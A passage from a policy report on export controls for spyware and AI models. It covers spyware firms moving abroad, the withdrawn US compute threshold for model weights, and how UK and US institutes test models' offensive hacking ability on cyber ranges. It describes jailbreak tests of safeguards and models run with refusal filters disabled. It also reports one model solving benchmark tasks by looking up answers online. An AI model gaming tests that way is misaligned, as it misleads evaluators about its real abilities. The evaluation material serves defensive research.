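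Globes also reported that dozens of spyware developers were believed to have left Israel in the previous couple of years for Greece, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Its sources blamed the export restrictions and American pressure, but also the Israeli government's plan to overhaul the courts, which had led other people in the country to consider leaving.

Some of the foreign operations are older than the restrictions. QuaDream set up a Cypriot reseller, InReach Technologies, in 2017 to promote its products outside Israel and get round export controls, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a March 2026 study of middlemen in the trade. The 2021 cut to Israel's list cannot have caused this, because in 2017 the list was still long and the ministry was about to relax its rules.

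The same problem of timing applies to Intellexa, the best-known firm abroad. Its founder, the former Israeli intelligence commander Tal Dilian, sells the spyware Predator from Greece and North Macedonia, and Globes names Intellexa among the businesses that gained from Israel's stricter policy. But Dilian was already running a surveillance company in Cyprus in 2019, so the shorter list did not cause his move abroad, though it may have brought him customers and staff. The United States was still able to sanction him and several Intellexa companies in March 2024, despite their foreign base. The firm seems to have survived the sanctions, since ICIJ's *Predator spyware firm Intellexa resurgent after U.S. sanctions* describes a recovery.

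Evidence on Spain is thinner and comes mostly from one article in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which La Marea's *'Hackers' israelíes especializados en 'software' espía se trasladan a Barcelona, según 'Haaretz'* (2024) summarises. According to the article, a team of vulnerability researchers had recently left BlueOcean, an Israeli-owned company in Singapore, for Barcelona. Another team, led by NSO's first researcher, had moved to Spain more than a year earlier as part of founding a company called Defense Prime. An executive estimated that there were about six such elite Israeli groups and that half had moved to Spain.

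Export controls are only one possible reason for these moves. The BlueOcean team was already outside Israel when it moved. War may also explain why people left Israel after October 2023. *Israeli tech entrepreneurs engineers Google Microsoft are seeking refuge in Europe* (Burke, 2024) describes waves of technology workers leaving for Europe, most of whom had nothing to do with spyware. In 2024 the United States also began refusing visas to people in the spyware business, and JNS's sources say that some researchers had gone to foreign companies because they feared personal sanctions.

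An industry source told JNS that Israeli specialists in Barcelona, Singapore, Cyprus, Malta and Dubai sell their products "without regulatory oversight". For the European locations this is wrong, at least on paper. Spain, Cyprus, Greece and Malta all apply the European Union's dual-use controls, which include the Wassenaar entries, so a firm that moves there from Israel comes under a European licensing authority instead of the Israeli one. The firm might still prefer this if the European authority scrutinises exports less closely. Dubai and Singapore are outside the EU's system, so they are stronger examples of a possible escape from its controls.

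Some firms adapted without leaving. Paragon Solutions, founded to sell only to democracies, had about 200 employees in 2023 and avoided the trouble that closed QuaDream. American investors bought it in late 2024. But spyware sold to a permitted country can still be misused. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) reports that the government of Italy, which is on Israel's list of 37 permitted destinations, used Paragon's spyware against human rights defenders.

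### Whether the controls reduced supply or use

JNS cites media reports that Israel had 18 offensive cyber companies in 2021 and six in 2023. If those counts are right, the Israeli industry shrank sharply, and the shorter list combined with the American measures is a likely cause. But the counts are not evidence that less spyware was available to the governments that wanted it, because the researchers could continue their work elsewhere.

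The largest public attempt to map the whole market is the dataset that Graham and colleagues updated in 2025. It contains 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, up from 435 in 42 countries in the first edition. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31. Graham and colleagues conclude that the market is growing despite the sanctions and visa bans. But the increase comes partly from better searching, as it did in the 1999 count of foreign encryption products. Of the 130 new entries, only 43 were established in 2024 and only four were spyware vendors. The data also cannot show what the market would have looked like without controls.

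The use of spyware is even harder to measure. The Atlantic Council says that the first edition of the dataset, from September 2024, does not record how the spyware was used, and that export authorities such as Israel's do not publish the sales they track.

Controls might also have made spyware more expensive without stopping its sale. In the Atlantic Council's 2026 study, people from the industry said that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 per cent to the price of an exploit. At 15 per cent, three brokers would raise the price by about half. The study argues that such markups put the best tools out of reach of smaller states, and it gives examples of buyers using middlemen to get round trade restrictions. Bangladesh, which bans direct trade with Israel, acquired Israeli surveillance technology in 2018 through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. But brokers also work where no controls apply,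 because they know both the researchers and the buyers, so the markup does not show how much controls add to the price.

No published study appears to have measured the effect of export controls on the supply or use of spyware. A convincing study would need sales records from before and after November 2021, including sales by the firms that moved, and a way to separate the effect of Israel's decision from that of the American listing in the same month.

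## The AI Diffusion Rule and its computing threshold

The Wassenaar entries cover an AI model only if someone specially designed or modified it for intrusion. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first American rule to put AI models as such on the Commerce Control List, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule dealt with the worldwide sale of advanced chips, but it also created a code, 4E091, for model weights. The BIS document *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) cites, among other reasons, the danger that better models would support "powerful offensive cyber operations". The code relied on the amount of computing used to train a model and did not test for that ability.

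BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. China's draft controls of October 2026 use the same computing threshold.

### Closed weights and 10^26 operations

A model's weights came under 4E091 if the developer kept them private and used at least 10^26 operations to train the model. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the count included later training such as fine-tuning. A developer therefore could not stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

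Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a further exemption for closed models whose training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would exceed the basic threshold but need no licence, because a foreign buyer could already download something at least as good.

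This exemption made the rule's threshold partly incremental, because the control would have loosened automatically as open-weight models improved, presumably including Chinese ones. President Clinton suspended the foreign-availability rules for encryption in 1996, whereas the Diffusion Rule built a version of them into its definition of the controlled item. But someone would have had to judge which open-weight model was best and what it would take to match it, and a computing threshold is supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

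Many companies start from an open-weight model and train it further in private. The rule controlled the resulting weights only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. A company that took an open model of 2 × 10^26 operations and added 4 × 10^25 could export the new weights without a licence, but would need one if it added 10^26.

The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on chips under American export controls, so a company could not avoid it simply by moving its training to another country and using the same chips. A laboratory in Toronto that used such chips would have needed American permission, or a licence exception, to send its weights anywhere.

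### How a small change crosses the line

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model trains on). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameter.

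AI companies rarely publish N or D. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and 60 training tokens for each. That makes 27 trillion tokens, and the estimate is

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

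The table compares this guess with two slightly different models and with the figures Nesov had assumed before.

| Version | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's guess | 450 billion | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Same model, more text | 450 billion | 38 trillion | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Larger model, same tokens per parameter | 530 billion | 31.8 trillion | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
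| Nesov's earlier guess | 650 billion | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10^26 | Yes |

A model with 18 per cent more parameters would have needed a licence, although it would probably be only slightly better at any task, including breaking into computers. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. A company could start with the first model in the table, use another 2.7 × 10^25 operations on that stage, and reach the threshold without changing N or D.

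Nesov's two guesses differ by a factor of four, and the second came only after Anthropic disclosed that it used less computing than outsiders had assumed. A regulator could not rely on estimates like these and would need the developer's own records.

### Country tiers and locked server rooms

Exporting model weights over the threshold to any destination required a licence unless a licence exception applied. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, and whether an export was allowed depended mainly on where the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

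| Recipient's headquarters | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Mostly free of licences within tier 1 | No licence if the recipient keeps them outside tier 3 and meets the security conditions |
| Tier 2: most of the world | Presumption of approval until the country used up its quota, then denial | Presumption of denial |
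| Tier 3: Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The standard chip quota for a tier 2 country was equivalent to about 50,000 high-end chips, and a country could double it by giving the US government certain assurances. The rule had no equivalent allowance for model weights. An American company could store its weights in its own data centre in Brazil, but BIS would have treated an Indian company much like a Chinese one and normally would not have let it get a copy, even for an office in London.

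The rule exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in tier 1 countries, so a Chinese researcher at an American laboratory could have kept working with the weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic at first had no such exemption.

The rule also did not restrict remote access to models. Under the text reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), approved data centres could offer API access to models unless the government put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. An attacker abroad could therefore have used a controlled model through its provider's website. The rule instead addressed the risk that someone would obtain the weights and run the model without any provider monitoring its use.

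The security conditions were meant to prevent theft. Operators had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting meant to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a tier 3 country.

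Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could copy out the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the connection had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights in six months requires about 63 kilobytes per second. Most home internet connections are faster than that, so the API requirement would have applied to nearly any useful connection.

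### Why compute appeals to regulators

BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie. A company also has to reserve its chips before a training run starts, so it can tell months in advance whether it will need a licence.

An auditor can check the total number of operations used in training from a data centre's records, without testing the model. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. If 25,000 of them run at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. It would be difficult to hide that many chips for that long.

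Key length appealed to regulators in the 1990s for much the same reasons, but it became outdated as computers got faster. A compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve and developers can reach the same capability with less computing, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as rising "software efficiency". In January 2025 the threshold was about double the training compute of the most advanced models, so no existing model needed a licence. BIS presumably expected later frontier models to exceed it.

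On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer operations to train than the rule's threshold of 10^26 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

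Kaplan's statement shows that a company can advance the frontier with models trained below the threshold. It does not show that the Diffusion Rule would have missed the models in the June 2026 order, because "most" allows for exceptions and Nesov thinks Fable and Mythos may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

Nesov also guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using the new methods could match it with about 10^26. The rule might then have controlled the first model of this kind but missed later ones that were just as capable.

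### Why it fails for cyber capability

Compute is an even worse guide to a single skill such as hacking. Kaplan's figures for three older models suggest how much a developer's choice of training can matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

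Reinforcement learning seems to explain much of the difference. It uses computing too, and the published comparison does not report how much, so these scores are not direct evidence against a compute threshold. They also measure general ability rather than hacking. But a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at finding software flaws, and the rule would have counted the operations regardless of their purpose.

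The training total also excludes anything users do with the model later. An agent with good tools may find flaws that the bare model would miss, and a user can run a hundred agents on the same program.

In response, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026. It had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

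At 60 tokens per parameter, 10^25 operations corresponds to a model with about 170 billion active parameters, compared with about 530 billion for 10^26. The lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many that are no use to an attacker, and better training methods would make it less effective over time too. Those drawbacks may be acceptable in a law that requires companies to test their models and report the results, but they are much harder to justify in one that stops companies from exporting. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do, and Kaplan's proposal for pacing AI development includes evaluations of finished models.

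### Objections and withdrawal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions, but neither deadline was enforced. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

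The law firm Perkins Coie called the AI Diffusion Rule's controls and exceptions arguably the most complex BIS had ever issued. The rule's country tiers split the European Union, with ten members in tier 1 and the other 17, including Poland and Austria, in tier 2.

The protests were probably mostly about chips. Limits on chip sales would have affected companies and governments immediately, while the control on weights did not yet apply to any model. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that a control on weights was unworkable. Because BIS never enforced the rule, there are no licence decisions to study and no way to tell whether developers would have moved abroad.

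BIS left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Code 4E091 was still there, unenforced, when BIS issued its order against Anthropic in June 2026. BIS removed it through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The new rule is about access to computing. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips have been able to rent them in third countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) attributes this to BIS guidance from 2009, confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the export regulations.

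BIS narrowed this position by controlling the chips rather than declaring that remote use is an export. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another place that was in tier 3. The same applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after receiving the chips. Centres that already did so have 90 days to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users.

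The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. This is about 760 high-end chips by Perkins Coie's conversion for the old quotas. At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a training run among them.

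The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be passed on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.)

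The Bureau of Industry and Security lists cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption among the threats that justify the new rule, but the rule does not control models. If a company in Shanghai rents 5,000 advanced chips in Malaysia to train its own model, the data centre's supplier needs a licence. The rule does not apply when someone in Shanghai asks an American model to find the flaws in a program. It is less clear whether it applies when a Chinese company makes very heavy use of a model running in an overseas data centre, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and running a model also takes chips.

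## How government institutes test models for offensive cyber capability

Having a model try to break into a simulated network tests its offensive capability more directly than counting the operations used to train it. Two government bodies publish results from such tests: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release to the public.

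### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks and that its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The Wassenaar entries on intrusion software therefore probably do not cover it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of unfixed, or zero-day, flaws. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to repair such flaws before this or a similar model became widely available, so it gave access only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits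 and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page.

Glasswing works somewhat like a private licensing system, in which the company decides whom to trust with the model. The head start it gives defenders lasts only until other developers catch up. UK AISI found within a month that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed nearly as well, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected.

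In June Anthropic sold the next version as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2. A tester therefore has to decide whether to measure the underlying model or the product that customers can use.

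### The tasks

The simplest tests are isolated puzzles called capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, on a target system, and the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve it. UK AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). CAISI uses 285 difficult puzzles from a university training site.

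Other tests use flaws from real software. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repaired it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 milestones for each flaw, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses. Since the model starts with the patch, the test measures how well it exploits a flaw that somebody else has found.

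Testing whether a model can find unknown flaws is harder, because nobody has a complete list of them to check its answers against. A tester can hide known flaws and see whether the model rediscovers them, but must then make sure the model did not learn about them in training.

The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. UK AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a 32-step route from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial site. In both, the model begins with access to the network, and the designers have built in a route for it to find. A model that solves every puzzle might still fail on a range, because it has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes.

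### Tools, budgets and safeguards

The tester runs the model as an agent, with software tools and a program that feeds the tools' results back to it. Each attempt has a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when comparing models over time, up to 50 million for its harder puzzles, and 100 million for The Last Ones. At Mythos Preview's list prices, 100 million tokens cost at most $12,500, which a criminal gang could afford.

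A model's score depends heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. A score therefore applies only to the limit used in the test, and the model may be able to do far better with a higher one.

To measure the most a model can do, a tester also has to stop it from refusing. CAISI distinguishes system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests, from the model's own trained tendency to refuse. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which includes American models for comparison, the system-level safeguards were off but the trained refusals remained, so some of the scores may be too low.

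Safeguards need separate tests, with all of them switched on. CAISI sends a model 30 plainly malicious requests, then repeats them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also gives the model ten ExploitBench tasks and counts how many messages the model completes, up to 300, before it refuses or a filter intervenes. The second test is useful because an exploit task may not look malicious, so a model that rejects every obviously malicious request might still complete it. CAISI also tested the original and revised safeguards on Fable 5 in June 2026.

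Companies run similar tests. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, a large improvement on the 59 per cent refused by the older GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

### Scoring and comparison

The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. Some published scores already allow for repetition. OpenAI, for example, counts one of its own ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so that result is not directly comparable with UK AISI's success rate.

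Luck can also strongly affect a result based on ten attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GPT-5.5 completed the same range twice in ten attempts, too small a difference to show that it was weaker than Mythos Preview.

The UK's AI Security Institute compares models with people by estimating a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long an expert would need. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate the horizon grows by a factor of 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 under the institute's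 previous estimate of a doubling every eight months.

These estimates depend on a small amount of human data. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to guess how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the longest task the model could handle.

CAISI compares models by combining the results of several benchmarks. It uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91 per cent of the time.

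### Results in 2026

UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access to them. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a multi-step test. On average it reached step 22, compared with step 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

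The institute then received a newer version of the same model, and the results improved again. UK AISI first reported two successes for GPT-5.5, then three in its May comparison.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Budget or median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May figure | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
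| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

By July, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Four publicly released closed models had completed it.

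Zero Energy is a harder range that represents the network of a company doing sensitive research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Nobody planted a route for the models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours; the five hours in the headline refer to its fastest. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

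The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, by contrast, did not complete the institute's hardest range. The model that BIS restricted in June was therefore no longer at the frontier by the end of the year.

CAISI's figures from July 2026 show that the ranking of models can depend on the test.

| Model | ExploitBench: milestones reached, 41 flaws | CTF-Archive: puzzles solved, 285 tasks |
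|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |

Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits but slightly worse at puzzles. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher on UK AISI's expert puzzles, with 71.4 per cent against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. The institute's own earlier figure for Mythos Preview was 73 per cent, and the 4.4-point gap between the two Mythos figures is larger than GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead.

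Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks from the testing company Irregular. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent. If the tasks stayed the same, the success rate more than doubled between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5, a general model, scored higher than Mythos 5.1, at 67.6 per cent without its safeguards, but a control that covered only Mythos models would not have applied to it.

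### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on several tests and its release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and writing exploits as separate abilities.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index for exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI thinks the models had looked more alike than they were because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview instead of the stronger one that Glasswing members received in April, and because scores on several older benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show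 the difference.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Mythos Preview became available in April, but so did up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing members to spend on looking for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort.

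The best test of this may be curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. The result suggests that older models could already find most of what Mythos Preview could, but it comes from a single heavily checked program, and Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in this work was that it produced fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

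Whether a model needed a licence would depend on which ability the licensing authority chose to control. Under an incremental threshold, Mythos Preview would probably have needed one in April for its exploit writing, but the case for controlling its ability to find flaws would have been weak. Defenders need the ability to find flaws most, so a control aimed at exploit writing might harm them less, though they write exploits too.

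### From scores to thresholds

The major developers have frameworks that connect a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's has the most concrete cyber threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest level, if the model can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

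This threshold is absolute but has no score attached. Whoever applies it must decide what counts as "hardened" and "many", and whether success in a simulation is evidence about real systems. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. Before GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for that model, and it later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical.

UK AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the Critical ratings, because the models had only a general goal and found their own way into a network with stronger security. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, was more cautious. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings could be right if Irregular's targets were harder than Zero Energy. A company refused a licence could still use the difference between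 them to dispute the decision.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the cyber threshold if it helped attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This was closer to an incremental threshold, because the developer had to judge what attackers could do without the model. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro under the framework, and the model completed none of the CyScenarioBench runs.

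The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, but listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. In practice, Anthropic uses an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as its reference point. It describes the danger of making models "as capable as Mythos Preview" generally available, and built the Fable line with safeguards so that it could release models that capable.

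Crossing one of these thresholds does not normally stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for vetted security users. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also expects companies to weigh the benefits to defenders. A government could use these tests for an export threshold, but a mistake would be more serious, because crossing the threshold would bar foreign customers instead of adding a filter. The American government's threshold is classified, and the National Security Agency has authority over it.

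### Where the tests go wrong

Testers sometimes fail to bring out everything a model can do (weak elicitation), for example because the budget is too small, the tools are poor or the model refuses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but UK AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed the result, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In a licensing decision, this error could lead to the release of a model that should have been controlled. A model's failure should count in its favour only at the budget tested, so a regulator would want that budget to be at least what a capable attacker could afford.

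Scores can also be too high. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved some tasks in the Cybench benchmark by looking up the answers online. Reviewers found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for another OpenAI model. If a licence depended on that benchmark, a company could lose foreign sales because its model was good at searching the web. Testers can prevent such lookups by cutting off internet access, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy, though a real attacker's agent would have that access.

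Another problem is saturation, where the best models score close to the maximum. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen material about the older ones in training. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

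A saturated test can still show that a model has passed an absolute threshold, but it is nearly useless for an incremental one, because two models with perfect scores may differ greatly in ability. An agency might conclude that a new American model is no more capable than a foreign one when the test was too easy to tell them apart. Replacing a saturated test is slow. UK AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range, slightly longer than the time it estimates models take to double their time horizon, and models solved the range the first time the institute used it.

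Most targets are also easier than a well-run network. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no team watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended, although they still had no login details. Results from such ranges could lead a government to restrict a model whose attacks a competent security team would detect. Irregular's tests suggest this could happen. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but 52 per cent on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

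This objection does not apply to the many organisations whose networks nobody watches closely. An undefended range may be a fair test if a threshold is meant to protect hospitals and small water companies. A threshold meant to protect military networks needs a range with active defenders, which UK AISI plans to add.

Finally, a model can change after the test. UK AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an earlier version, while Glasswing members apparently received the stronger version that later completed both ranges. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not. A decision based on the first report would have underestimated the model people were using.

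Safeguards can also change between testing and release. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter ones. A licence would have to specify the model version, its safeguards and which changes require a new test. Testing every update could leave a company that releases a new version every few weeks waiting for much of the year, but if no update required a test, a company could have a weak version tested and sell a stronger one.

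### Access and powers

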